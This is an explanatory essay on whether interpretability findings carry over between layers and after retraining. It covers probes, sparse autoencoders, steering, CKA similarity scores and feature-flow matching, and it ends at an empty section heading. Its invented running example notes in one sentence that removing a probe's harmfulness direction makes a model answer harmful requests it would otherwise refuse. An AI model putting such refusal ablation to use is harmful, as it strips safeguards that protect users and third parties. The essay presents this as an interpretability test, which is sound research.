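# Whether interpretability findings from one layer of a model hold at other layers and after retraining

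## Layers, features and what it means for a finding to survive

Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to explain how a neural network produces its behaviour by examining its parameters (the numbers set by training) and its activations (the numbers it computes while processing an input). Most now study language models, which predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, from the text so far. A typical finding is that some direction in the activations at layer 12 of a certain model separates harmful requests from harmless ones. People tend to shorten this to "the model represents harmfulness", which leaves out both the layer and the training run. Whether the shorter claim is justified depends on what happens to the direction at layer 6 or layer 20, in the next fine-tuned version of the model, and in a model retrained from scratch.

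### The residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first turns each token into a vector, a list of d numbers, where d runs from several hundred in small models to tens of thousands in large ones. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, and each layer computes an update and adds it to what was already there:

h_l = h_(l-1) + block_l(h_(l-1))

Here h_0 is the token's starting vector, h_l is the vector after layer l, and block_l is everything that layer l computes. Applying the rule over and over gives

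h_l = h_0 + block_1(h_0) + block_2(h_1) + ... + block_l(h_(l-1))

so the vector at any depth is the starting vector plus everything the layers have added up to that point. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. They treat it as a communication channel: it does no processing of its own, and the layers exchange information only by reading from it and adding to it. After the last layer, an output matrix called the unembedding converts the vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary.

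Each block has two parts, attention and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP). Attention moves information between tokens. An attention head compares the current token with the earlier ones, gives each a weight, and copies in a weighted mixture of information from their vectors. The update for one token therefore also depends on the vectors of earlier tokens, which the formula above does not show. The MLP works on each token separately. It multiplies the token's vector by a matrix, applies a non-linear function to each of the resulting numbers, which are its neurons, and multiplies by a second matrix to get back to d numbers.

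One shared stream makes it plausible that a direction found at one layer would work at another. As Elhage and colleagues point out, information stays in the stream once a layer has added it, unless a later layer actively deletes it. Suppose layer 5 adds a vector v whenever a request concerns weapons. Then v is still a term in the sum at layer 12 and at layer 20, in the same coordinates, and a tool that looks for v could look at either depth. The same point can be put exactly. Let w be a direction and let w·h, the dot product, measure how far h extends along it. Then

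w·h_18 = w·h_12 + w·block_13(h_12) + ... + w·block_18(h_17)

The reading at layer 18 is the reading at layer 12 plus what the six layers in between add along w. If they add very little, the reading barely changes. If they add the same amount for every input, all the readings shift together, so a cut-off chosen at layer 12 is no longer right, but the ranking of the inputs stays the same. If they add amounts that vary between inputs and are large compared with the original differences, the ranking can change too.

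Training does not require those additions to be small. It adjusts the parameters to improve the final prediction, and any arrangement of the middle layers that gives the same predictions does equally well. Limited space in the stream also creates some pressure to reuse it. Elhage and colleagues estimate that at layer 25 of a 50-layer transformer, the layers below have about a hundred neurons for every dimension they can use to pass information on, because a single MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. They saw hints that some heads and neurons free up space by reading a piece of information and writing its negative. A direction that means "weapons" at layer 5 could therefore mean something else by layer 15.

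The short note *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* goes further and objects to the argument from addition itself. If a researcher adds v to the stream at layer 12, the vector at layer 18 generally doesn't change by v, because layers 13 to 18 receive altered inputs and respond non-linearly. The vector at layer 18 is still a sum, but most of its terms are different. The note therefore argues that researchers should judge methods that rely on additive changes by their results and stop appealing to the architecture. This seems right. The objection applies more strongly to changing activations than to reading them, since reading leaves every term unchanged, but a researcher who only reads activations still has no guarantee about what later layers add.

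### Features and the tools for finding them

A feature is an interpretable unit of a model's representation. In most work it is a direction that is active on few inputs. For example, the activation vector might have a large component along one direction when the text mentions the Golden Gate Bridge, and almost none otherwise. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, sets a stricter standard, requiring a feature's activation both to predict the concept and to be causally relevant to it. Single neurons often make poor features, because one neuron may respond to several unrelated concepts. The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a model represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them nearly perpendicular directions. Some concepts may not be directions at all, and the survey treats the idea that concepts are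 directions as a useful approximation that holds in some settings.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) searches for features without labels. Its encoder takes an activation vector x and computes a strength f_i(x), zero or positive, for each entry i in a large dictionary. Its decoder then rebuilds the vector as

x ≈ b + f_1(x) d_1 + f_2(x) d_2 + ...

where b is a constant and d_i is the decoder vector of feature i, the direction which that feature contributes. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the strengths, and the penalty drives most of them to zero. To give an idea of scale, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, built dictionaries of up to 34 million features for Claude 3 Sonnet, a model from the company Anthropic, with fewer than 300 of them active on an average token. Researchers name a feature by looking at the texts that activate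 it. An ordinary SAE fits the activations at one place in one model, though relatives of it cover more ground: transcoders imitate what an MLP computes, and crosscoders share one dictionary among several layers or models.

A linear probe starts with a concept and some labelled examples. It computes a score w·h + b, with w and b fitted so that, for instance, harmful requests score high and harmless ones score low. The usual measure of success is the AUC, the chance that the probe scores a random harmful request above a random harmless one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A good probe shows that the information is present at that layer. As Barez and colleagues stress, it doesn't show that the model uses the information, since activations can hold leftovers from earlier processing that no later layer uses.

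Steering changes the activations instead of reading them. The researcher replaces h with h + αv, where α sets the strength, or subtracts the component of h along v. A common choice of v is the average activation on one kind of input minus the average on another. If the behaviour shifts in the predicted way, the researcher has causal evidence that the direction affects it.

The logit lens, introduced by the blogger nostalgebraist in *interpreting GPT* (2020), applies the unembedding to a middle layer to see which tokens already score highest there. This is possible because the stream has the same width at every layer, but it assumes that the middle layers encode things as the last layer does. Features may take different forms at different layers, which Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues call "representational drift" in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023).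 Their tuned lens learns a matrix and a constant for each layer, which convert that layer's vectors into the form that the unembedding takes as input.

A circuit is a set of components or features, with the connections between them, that together produce a behaviour. The standard example is the induction circuit, which continues repeated sequences. One attention head records, at each token, which token came before it. A head in a later layer uses these records to find which token followed the current one last time, and raises the predicted probability of that token coming next. A circuit runs through several layers, so a claim about a circuit covers more than one layer.

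### How researchers come to study one layer

Part of the reason is that training a large SAE takes a lot of compute, and a 24-layer model would need 24 of them for the residual stream alone. Templeton and colleagues trained theirs on the residual stream halfway through the model, partly because the stream is smaller than the MLP layer and so takes less compute to work with, and partly because they thought the middle was likely to contain interesting, abstract features. According to *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026), the standard heuristic in steering is to use the middle layer, and practitioners otherwise choose by trial and error.

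Probes take little compute, so researchers can try them at every layer and usually choose the layer by score. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) fits a simple classifier at every layer, scores each on examples not used for fitting, and uses the layer with the best average score.

These are all sensible ways to find a layer where something works, but poor ways to learn about the other layers. If a layer was chosen because it scored highest out of 24, its lead over its neighbours tends to be partly luck. A layer picked by convention may be the only one anybody examined.

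### Three tests of whether a finding holds elsewhere

Suppose a company wants to detect harmful requests to its 24-layer model (the model and numbers are invented). An engineer collects 600 requests, half of them harmful, records the activations at layer 12, and fits a probe that reaches an AUC of 0.95 on held-out requests. Removing the probe's direction at layer 12 also makes the model answer many harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse. The engineer now wants to know whether these findings hold at layer 18.

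The frozen test applies the old probe, with the same w and b, to the activations at layer 18. The AUC is 0.58, barely better than guessing, because the layers in between have added a great deal along w that is unrelated to harm.

The refit test trains a new probe of the same kind at layer 18, on the same requests, and this probe reaches 0.96. The information is still there, but the engineer has to look along a different direction to find it. It is unsurprising for a finding to fail the frozen test and pass the refit test. The reverse should be rare, because the old probe is one of the candidates the fitting could have chosen. If the refit probe does clearly worse than the old one, that points to too few examples or a bad fit.

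Measuring the angle between the old and new probe vectors does not replace the frozen test. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes the angle, which measures whether the vectors point the same way, from transfer, which tests whether they give the same predictions. Suppose the third and eighth coordinates of the activations always rise and fall together. A probe that uses only the third is at right angles to one that uses only the eighth, but both rank every input identically.

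Passing the refit test is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the new probe may have learned something else that correlates with the labels. Tsatsos notes that harmful and harmless requests use visibly different words in most datasets of this kind, so a probe may be little more than a keyword detector. Such a probe could score well at almost any layer even if no representation of harm survived from one layer to the next. One safeguard is to compare the probe with a classifier that sees only the text. Barez and colleagues describe another, which is to train the same kind of probe on random labels to see how much of the accuracy comes from the probe's flexibility alone.

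In the intervention test, the engineer changes the activations at the new place and checks whether the model's behavior changes. Here the engineer removes the new direction at layer 18, and the model still refuses exactly as before. One possible explanation is that attention heads in layers 14 to 16 had already used the signal to trigger the refusal, so what remains of it at layer 18 no longer has any effect. The finding has passed the refit test and failed the intervention test. "The model represents harmfulness at layer 18" is true in the sense that a probe can read it there, but the stronger claim that the model relies on it there is unsupported.

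The engineer shouldn't conclude too much from the failure, though. Barez and colleagues caution that in experiments of this type, behaviour could also stay unchanged because the model kept a second copy of the information somewhere else. A success would need checking too, because a hard enough push in almost any direction disturbs the output. The engineer would need to compare the effect with that of equally large pushes in random directions.

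How much this matters depends on what the direction is for. The refitted probe at layer 18 would work well as an alarm, which only has to detect, but it would be useless for controlling refusals from that layer.

### Three kinds of change

Moving from layer 12 to layer 18 doesn't change the model, but retraining does. Retraining can mean either fine-tuning, which continues training an existing model on more data, or training a new model from scratch. These three cases differ in how much they change the coordinates.

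The residual stream has no privileged set of axes. Elhage and colleagues explain that one could rotate the whole stream, apply the matching rotation to every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, and get a model that behaves exactly as before. This doesn't affect comparisons between layers of a single model, because the rotation applies to all of them and the running sum keeps layer 18 in the same coordinates as layer 12. Those comparisons are difficult because the layers are at different stages of the computation.

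A fine-tuned copy starts with the original's parameters, and therefore with its coordinates and directions, so layer 12 of the copy is the obvious counterpart of layer 12 of the original. If the imaginary company fine-tunes its model to follow instructions better, the frozen test is the natural one to run first, since if the old classifier passes, the company would not have to collect labelled requests, record activations and fit a classifier again. Such reuse relies on what Tsatsos calls the preserved-representation assumption, that the successor keeps the base model's representation of harmfulness closely enough for the old classifier to go on working. This may not hold, because further training can change any part of the representation. Barez and colleagues warn that feature directions can rotate during fine-tuning, and that current dictionary methods cannot distinguish a feature that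 fine-tuning introduced from an old one that it rotated.

A model trained from scratch starts from fresh random parameters, so there is no reason to expect its axes to line up with those of an earlier run, even with the same architecture and data. If the two models differ in width, the old probe has the wrong number of entries and the dot product is undefined. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) argues that, for reasons like these, ordinary probes cannot in general be applied directly across architectures. A frozen test makes sense here only after researchers have found a translation between the two spaces. Otherwise the comparison has to rely on the refit and intervention tests.

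It is also unclear where to run them. If the new model has 36 layers, the counterpart of layer 12 of 24 might be layer 12 again, or it might be layer 18, which is at the same relative depth. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) discusses what "the same" could mean between two models that differ in architecture, starting parameters or training data. Trott's weakest criterion is that components in both models perform the same function, wherever they sit. Further criteria are that they sit at a similar depth, appear at a similar point in training, connect to other components in a similar way, or occupy a similar region of weight or activation space. Universality, the hypothesis that separately trained models learn the same features and circuits, could be true by some of these criteria and false by others. A report that a second model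 "has the same harmfulness direction" may mean only that a probe refitted halfway up that model also works.

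## Scoring how alike two layers are

Several scores measure how similarly two layers represent their inputs. A researcher who wants to know whether a finding at layer 12 holds at layer 18 could start with one of these scores, since most findings should carry over between layers that represent inputs in nearly the same way, without a separate test of every direction. The scores can also help decide which layers of two different models to compare. But layers can be similar in several senses, and the most popular score, centred kernel alignment (CKA), can be near 1 when a probe trained on one layer fails on the other, and near 0 when the probe works well.

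### From canonical correlation to CKA

Let X be a table of one layer's activations, with a row for each input and a column for each dimension, and let Y be the same kind of table for another layer on the same inputs. The usual first step is to centre both tables by subtracting each column's average from every entry in that column.

Older scores build on canonical correlation analysis (CCA). CCA finds a direction in X and a direction in Y along which the readings correlate most strongly. It then finds further pairs, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and the score is an average of the correlations. In *SVCCA*, Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017) applied CCA after dropping the directions along which the activations vary least. They compared layers during training and found that lower layers settle into their final representations before higher ones.

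A CCA score does not change if a layer's activations are rotated, stretched in some directions and shrunk in others, or put through any other invertible linear transformation. In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) argue that this is too permissive. They prove that a score with this property cannot distinguish between layers that have at least as many dimensions as there are inputs, provided the inputs' vectors are linearly independent. They also point out that the directions of greatest variation are similar across training runs, but a score unaffected by stretching gives them no more weight than the directions of least variation.

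Their alternative, linear CKA, compares relations between inputs. The dot product of two inputs' vectors measures how similarly a layer treats them, and the table XX' holds this number for every pair of inputs (the prime swaps rows and columns). CKA measures how well XX' lines up with YY':

CKA(X,Y) = ||Y'X||_F^2 / (||X'X||_F ||Y'Y||_F)

Here ||A||_F is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of A. The numerator equals the sum of the products of matching entries in XX' and YY', so it compares inputs, although it is written in terms of dimensions. The denominator keeps the score between 0 and 1. The two layers can have different widths because XX' and YY', the tables of dot products, each have one row and one column per input.

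Rotating Y doesn't change CKA, because rotation preserves every dot product. Multiplying all of Y by one positive number doesn't change it either, because the number cancels in the fraction. Stretching Y more in one direction than another does change the score. If CKA is exactly 1, Y is a rotated and rescaled copy of X on these inputs, so a linear probe refitted on Y can do as well as one fitted on X. A score below 1, however close, doesn't guarantee this.

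### Two small examples

Suppose a layer places four inputs at (2,0), (-2,0), (0,1) and (0,-1), and a later layer turns the whole arrangement by 90 degrees, to (0,2), (0,-2), (-1,0) and (1,0). The columns already average zero. Writing diag(8, 2) for the matrix with 8 and 2 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere,

X'X = diag(8, 2), Y'Y = diag(2, 8), and Y'X has rows (0, -2) and (8, 0)

CKA(X,Y) = (8² + 2²) / (√68 × √68) = 68/68 = 1

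A probe that reads the first coordinate gives 2, -2, 0 and 0 at the earlier layer, which separates the first input from the second. At the later layer it gives 0, 0, -1 and 1, so it no longer separates those inputs and instead separates the third from the fourth. A new probe that reads the second coordinate recovers the original readings. The finding therefore fails the frozen test and passes the refit test, although the two layers have a perfect CKA score.

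Ignoring rotation makes sense when comparing separately trained models, but it loses useful information when comparing layers of one model, because those layers share coordinates. Researchers also compare layers by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between an input's vectors at the two layers. The problem would be visible in that score here, which is zero for each of the four inputs because its two vectors are at right angles.

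For the second example, let X'X = diag(100, 1). The inputs vary a hundred times as much along the first direction as along the second, in variance, and the second happens to mark whether a request concerns weapons. A later layer deletes this direction and changes nothing else, so Y'Y and Y'X are both diag(100, 0):

CKA(X,Y) = 100² / (√(100² + 1²) × 100) = 100/√10001 ≈ 0.99995

The weapons feature is gone from the later layer, so no linear probe there can recover it and the refit test fails. Yet CKA differs from 1 only in the fifth decimal place. Cosine similarity is also little help here, since it is still 0.995 for an input that moves from (10,1) to (10,0).

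Kornblith and colleagues' analysis explains the result. They rewrite CKA as a weighted sum over pairs of directions, one from each layer, where each pair's weight is the product of the variances along the two directions. A direction with a hundredth of another's variance therefore gets a ten-thousandth of the weight when each is compared with itself. *The System Prompt Illusion* (2026), which uses CKA to measure how system prompts alter a language model's layers, derives a related limit. Small changes of any kind affect the score only at second order, so halving a small change cuts its effect to roughly a quarter.

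### Checking CKA against probes and accuracy

Something like the second example happens in real models. In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) deleted directions from the activations of a layer in BERT, an early transformer language model, starting with those of least variance. They counted a score as detecting the damage once the damaged layer scored as less similar to the original than the same layer of a BERT trained from a different random start. At the last layer, CKA did not detect the damage until they had deleted 97% of the directions, leaving about 23 of 768. By then, the accuracy of a probe that predicts whether a film review is positive had fallen from 80% to 63%, compared with 50% for guessing.

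A variant of CCA detected the removal once 55% of the directions were gone, when the probe's accuracy was still 75%. But it had the opposite weakness, rating layer 7 of two separately trained BERTs as less alike than layer 7 and any other layer of the same BERT. The orthogonal Procrustes distance rotates one set of activations to fit the other as closely as possible and measures the remaining difference. It detected the removal at about 85%, between the other two measures, when the probe's accuracy was 70%.

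CKA can also drop when nothing important has changed. In *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022) trained a small network to sort images into ten classes, recorded its last hidden layer on 10,000 images, and fitted a linear classifier that got about 91% of them right. They then moved the activations for one class progressively further away, in a direction that didn't cross the classifier's boundaries. CKA between the original and altered activations fell towards 0, but a single classifier still got over 90% right on both, so the frozen test passed. CKA fell because of the weighting described earlier. The moved class creates one direction of very large variance, which outweighs everything the two sets have in common. Moving a single image far enough has a similar effect.

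Davari and colleagues then retrained the network to keep its outputs while changing its CKA map, the grid of scores between every pair of its layers. Accuracy fell from 85.9% to 85.5% when they trained all the layers to look alike, and to 85.4% when they trained them all to look different. They also made the map resemble a Christmas tree or a goblin with little loss of accuracy. A large difference between two networks' maps therefore doesn't show that the networks behave differently, though ordinary training doesn't optimize for such maps.

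Noise and small samples also distort CKA scores. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) includes a short derivation showing that adding irrelevant noise to one of two otherwise identical representations lowers CKA. Using too few inputs raises it. With only two inputs, any two layers that distinguish them score exactly 1, because centring always places the inputs on opposite sides of the origin at equal distances. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, show that ordinary CKA can approach its maximum for unrelated data when dimensions far outnumber inputs. One corrected version, from *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (2020), leaves out each input's dot product with itself.

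There is good evidence for a narrower use of CKA, matching layers between networks. Kornblith and colleagues trained ten copies of a ten-layer image network from different random starts and, for each layer of one copy, looked for the most similar layer of another. The layer with the highest CKA score was at the same depth 99.3% of the time, compared with 15.1% for the best version of SVCCA. On transformers, all the scores did reasonably well and CKA's advantage mostly disappeared. Ding and colleagues' larger comparison also favours CKA on depth. Across 120 layers from ten BERTs, CKA distance from the best layer had a rank correlation of 0.905 with the loss in accuracy on the film-review probe, slightly higher than the 0.890 for Procrustes.

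CKA also works for recognising related models. *AttnDiff* (2026), which fingerprints language models by their attention patterns, reports a CKA of 0.9992 between Llama-2-7B and a model made by merging it with others, and low scores between unrelated families. Davari and colleagues say they do not mean to discredit CKA, and that the transformations they describe may never arise in many applications. They advise using several measures together, especially when nobody knows how a model was produced. That seems fair. A researcher can use CKA to choose which layers to compare, but still has to run the frozen and refit tests on the direction in question, and a score computed from activations alone cannot replace an intervention.

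### Maps of language models

Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, computed CKA maps for several families of language model, using a corrected version of the score and the activations at the last token of each text. The maps for GPT-2 XL (48 layers) and Pythia 2.8B (32 layers) show blocks of neighbouring layers that resemble one another more than they resemble layers outside the block. This suggests that representations change unevenly with depth, and that a probe is more likely to work when moved six layers within a block than when moved six layers across a boundary.

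*No Free Efficiency* (2026) notes that high CKA between layers shows that their geometry is similar, not that one layer copies another. Davari and colleagues also cite later work that traced similar blocks in large image networks to a few dominant inputs, so it would be worth recomputing a language model's map without its most extreme inputs before drawing strong conclusions from the boundaries.

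Sakajo, Hudi and colleagues (2026), in *StructLens*, object that cosine similarity compares each token only with itself at another layer, so it misses how a layer arranges tokens relative to one another. They build a tree for each layer by linking every token to the earlier token whose vector is closest. In Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, small connected pieces of the tree cover unbroken stretches of text increasingly often until about the middle of the model, then less often. Shuffling the tokens weakens this pattern. The middle layers therefore group nearby tokens more than the early and late layers do, which is a further reason to doubt that a middle layer can represent the whole model.

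### Models that agree in representation but not in reasoning

The same scores can compare layers of different models. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, tested whether a high score means that the models reason alike, using 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions. Their main comparison covers 14 models (91 pairs) with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. They split each model's layers at the point where a probe first predicts better than chance whether the model will answer correctly. The average CKA between models is 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it.

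In the middle layers, pairs of models also scored as more similar on problems where they gave different answers (0.951) than on problems where they gave the same answer (0.906). The models were more alike on problems that at most four of them solved (0.897) than on problems that at least ten solved (0.830). Mathematics was the exception, with 0.76 on the hard problems and 0.89 on the easy ones. Usama and Chang suggest that arithmetic allows few correct methods, so models that succeed have to work similarly, but they proposed this explanation after seeing the results.

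They also trained a probe to predict whether one model would answer correctly. It predicted another model's correctness 66% of the time, only slightly better than the 62.9% from always guessing the more common outcome. Removing the directions that predict correctness changed 1.5% of answers, or 5.5% on a larger set of problems. Usama and Chang conclude that the models share this information without using it. That doesn't quite follow, because a direction that tracks whether a model will be right need not be the one that selects its answer. Removing it could leave the answers unchanged even if the two models reasoned identically.

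The late layers may well compute different things, but the fall to 0.274 doesn't establish this, because Davari and colleagues' moved class shows that a CKA score can be low while a classifier still works. Establishing it would take interventions on matching parts of both models. The study has stronger evidence against reading too much into high scores. Untrained models, with random parameters, averaged 0.864 with one another, against 0.612 for trained ones, and a measure based on shared nearest neighbours also rated the untrained models more alike. A CKA of 0.86 between two models might therefore reflect little more than a common architecture, so any such figure should come with a comparison with untrained models.

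### Stitching, deleting and swapping layers

Functional comparisons test whether the rest of the model can use a layer's output. In model stitching, a researcher might run a model up to layer 12, pass the result through a learned, usually linear map, and feed it into layer 19 of the same model or some layer of another one. The researcher trains only the map. If the combined model predicts nearly as well as the original, the later layers can use what layer 12 provides. The tuned lens from the previous section is an extreme case that connects a middle layer directly to the unembedding.

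Stitching handles both of the small examples better than CKA does. A linear map can undo the 90-degree turn, but no map can restore the deleted weapons direction, so predictions would get worse if the later layers depended on it. Stitching is in effect a refit test with the model's own later layers in place of the probe, and because it measures behaviour, it also gives some evidence about causal role. However, it tests everything the later layers depend on at once, so a good overall result could hide the loss of one rarely used feature. The map may also learn to do some of the computation of the layers it skips. Usama and Chang report that earlier stitching experiments between models succeed at early and middle layers and fail at late ones, which matches their CKA results.

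Deleting a layer amounts to stitching its two neighbours together without a learned map. If a researcher removes layer 13, the residual stream carries layer 12's output unchanged to layer 14. Lad and colleagues deleted each layer, one at a time, from four GPT-2 and four Pythia models, and also tried swapping each pair of neighbouring layers, all without retraining. They report that the models kept 72–95% of their original top predictions. Middle layers tolerated both changes well, and swapping did less harm than deleting. Deleting or swapping the first layer was catastrophic in every model, and swapping the last two layers was catastrophic in some.

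Removing a layer is a kind of frozen test, because the later layers have to use an earlier layer's output without retraining. The result is encouraging for anyone who wants to move a probe by a layer or so in the middle of a model, but it covers only small steps. Layer 14 may work with layer 12's output while layer 19 would not, because small changes add up over depth. The test text was also general, and most of a model's predictions on such text could stay the same even if the model lost information about something as uncommon as a harmful request. Robustness also doesn't prove that neighbouring layers do the same thing. Lad and colleagues suggest that the residual stream lets many paths contribute to the same prediction, so other paths make up for the missing layer.

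### Four proposed stages

From these experiments and several others, Lad and colleagues propose that language models work in four stages. In the first, detokenization, attention in the earliest layers concentrates on nearby tokens and assembles pieces of words and names into units. In the second, feature engineering, the model builds up features of meaning. A probe for whether a word has the same sense in two sentences becomes more accurate through the early layers and peaks around the middle, although the logit lens shows that next-token predictions are still uncertain at that depth.

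From about the midpoint, the model turns these features into predictions, a stage Lad and colleagues call prediction ensembling. Neurons that promote particular tokens start to appear there and are most common at roughly 85% of the model's depth. In the last few layers, neurons that suppress particular tokens outnumber those that promote them, and the model narrows its prediction, a stage the researchers call residual sharpening. As evidence, they ran blocks of five layers twice and found that repeating blocks from the later half made the final prediction more confident.

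If the stages are real, relative depth is a better guide than layer number for matching layers across models of different sizes, and information that a probe finds halfway through a model may have a different role, or none, near the output. Lad and colleagues add that the boundaries are approximate, one layer may take part in several stages, and individual tokens may be processed along different paths. The stages also describe averages over many neurons and tokens, so a particular feature could pass through a boundary unchanged or disappear in the middle of a stage. Checking this requires following the feature from layer to layer.

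## Following sparse autoencoder features from layer to layer

A researcher who wants to follow a feature through a model usually starts with a separate SAE for each layer. Each SAE learns its own dictionary of features, in an order that depends on the training run, so feature 3,465 at layer 5 has no particular connection to feature 3,465 at layer 6. The researcher has to decide which feature in the second dictionary, if any, matches a given feature in the first. The answer depends heavily on what counts as the same feature and, to a surprising extent, on which SAEs the researcher uses.

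### Three criteria for the same feature

By one criterion, two features are the same if their decoder vectors point in nearly the same direction. Researchers usually measure this with cosine similarity, which needs only the weights of the two SAEs. Unrelated vectors in a high-dimensional space are almost always close to perpendicular. In GPT-2 Small, which has 768 dimensions, the best match for a random vector among 24,576 other random vectors would have a cosine of only about 0.15. A cosine of 0.5 is therefore good evidence that two features are related, even though their vectors are 60 degrees apart.

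By another criterion, two features are the same if they are active on the same tokens. Checking this requires running the model on a lot of text. By the last criterion, two features are the same if their explanations mean the same thing. Public SAEs often come with these explanations, which are short descriptions written by a language model that has seen the texts on which each feature is most active.

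These criteria can disagree. Suppose a feature for the word "panic" has the direction (1,0) at layer 5, and layer 6 reads it and adds an equal amount along (0,1). The feature now points along (1,1), and its cosine with the old direction is 1/√2, or 0.71, although it is active on exactly the same tokens. If each of the next five layers adds an equal amount along a new perpendicular direction, the cosine between layers 5 and 11 is only 1/√7, or 0.38, even though the cosine between neighbouring layers stays above 0.8 from layer 6 on.

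A feature's description can change from layer to layer even when the inputs that activate it barely change. Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, traced a panic feature through the first six layers of GPT-2 Small. Its activations had a correlation of at least 0.96 with those of its counterpart at the next layer, but the descriptions ranged from instances of the word "panic" to words about urgency or crisis. Most of that variation must come from GPT-3.5, which wrote the descriptions. Balcells and colleagues suggest using such mismatches to find bad descriptions.

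### Matching by direction

Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (2024), in *Mechanistic Permutability*, matched whole dictionaries at once. They used Gemma 2 2B, an open 26-layer model from Google, and Gemma Scope, a public set of SAEs for it with 16,384 features per layer. For example, the method matches layer 19 with layer 20 as follows.

1. Each feature in these SAEs has a threshold θ, and the SAE sets its strength to zero unless the encoder's reading exceeds θ. The researchers multiply the feature's decoder vector by θ, divide its encoder weights by θ and set the threshold to 1. The SAE's output stays the same, but the length of the decoder vector now reflects the scale at which the feature operates. This matters because activation vectors grow longer with depth.
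2. They compute the squared distance between the rescaled weights of every feature at layer 19 and every feature at layer 20.
3. A standard algorithm finds the one-to-one pairing, or permutation, with the smallest total distance.
4. For layers further apart, they either repeat the procedure directly or chain together the pairings of neighbouring layers.

If v_i and u_j are the rescaled decoder vectors at the two layers, the decoder part of the problem is to choose the permutation P that minimises

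||v_1 - u_P(1)||² + ||v_2 - u_P(2)||² + ...

The algorithm must pair every feature, even those with no real counterpart, so a large distance within a pair suggests a bad match.

Balagansky and colleagues checked the matched features by having GPT-4o mini compare their descriptions. Pairs that were closer together had the same meaning more often, but almost no pairs did before about layer 10. Starting from layers 10, 12 and 20, matched features stayed similar in meaning for about five layers. Over longer distances, direct matching worked better than chaining.

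They also tried skipping a layer by encoding the activations at one layer, assigning each feature's strength to its match in the next layer, decoding with that next layer's dictionary and letting the model continue from there. From about layer 10 onwards, this did little harm to the model's predictions. However, feeding in the earlier layer's own reconstruction, without any matching, worked equally well at later layers and better at early ones. The experiment is therefore mostly evidence that neighbouring layers have similar activation vectors, which Lad and colleagues' deletion experiments had already suggested.

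The poor matches in early layers may be partly due to uneven sparsity in the SAEs. The SAEs for layers 0 to 5 averaged between 59 and 141 active features per token, with large jumps from one layer to the next, while those for layers 6 to 24 averaged between 69 and 83. When Balagansky and colleagues chose SAEs with more even sparsity, the matched features reconstructed the next layer much better. Uneven sparsity is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the jumps end by layer 6 and the poor matches continue to about layer 10. Balagansky and colleagues also suggest that early features may respond to more unrelated things, which would make them harder to describe.

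A one-to-one pairing cannot show where a new feature came from. To trace this, Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*, compared each residual stream feature with the dictionaries for the previous layer's residual stream, the current layer's MLP output and the current layer's attention output. They recorded the highest cosine similarity in each dictionary. If only the residual match is good, the feature probably carried over from the previous layer. If the MLP or attention match is also good, that component probably modified the feature. If the MLP or attention match is good but the residual match is poor, that component probably created it. They linked the best matches from layer to layer to form what they call a flow graph.

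One of their graphs ends at a layer-24 feature for particle physics and the Standard Model. It includes a feature at layer 7 whose best match in the MLP concerns datasets and measurements (cosine 0.82) and whose best match at layer 6 concerns dark matter (cosine only 0.30). Another graph may explain why other researchers found that strengthening a layer-12 feature described as mentions of London could make the model write about fashion. The feature's best matches in the first half of the model concern fashion. These explanations are plausible, but it is easy to find a plausible explanation in a graph after seeing the result.

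In more systematic tests, Laptev and colleagues took active features in four kinds of text and checked which of their matched predecessors were active on the same token. In Gemma 2 2B, the largest group of features had no active predecessor, and they labelled this group "From nowhere". After layer 18, features that seemed to come from the MLP alone became rarer, while features carried over from the previous layer became more common.

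They then deleted predecessors to see whether the later feature switched off. Deleting the best match worked much better than deleting a random one of the top five, so decoder directions contain causal information. But in many cases, with none of its matched predecessors active, the later feature was about as likely to stay active as to switch off, and when it stayed active, something else in the model was producing it.

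In *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery*, Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026) estimated how many causal links matching features by decoder cosine similarity misses. They looked for cases in which a feature in the residual stream after layer 7 of Pythia-160M and a feature in layer 8's MLP output together predict a feature after layer 8. They found 262,735 candidates and tested each by deleting the MLP feature, which changed the later feature by at least two of its standard deviations in 38,125 cases. In 88.0% of those cases, neither earlier feature had a cosine of 0.7 or more with the later one, and in 62.1% neither reached 0.4.

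High cosines predicted strong effects fairly reliably. When the MLP feature and the later feature had a cosine of at least 0.7, deleting the MLP feature had a strong effect 70.2% of the time. Cosine similarity also missed a smaller share of the strong cases in Gemma-3-4B, where 53.6% fell below 0.7 and 18.9% below 0.4, though Droste and colleagues tested only the 30,000 top-ranked candidates there.

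A feature for Paris could help activate a feature for France without being the same feature, so there is no reason to expect their directions to match. The result therefore does not show that direction matching loses track of 88% of features. It weakens the case for flow graphs, which are supposed to show how features produce one another, more than it weakens the narrower claim that two features with nearly the same direction are usually related.

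### How many features survive a layer

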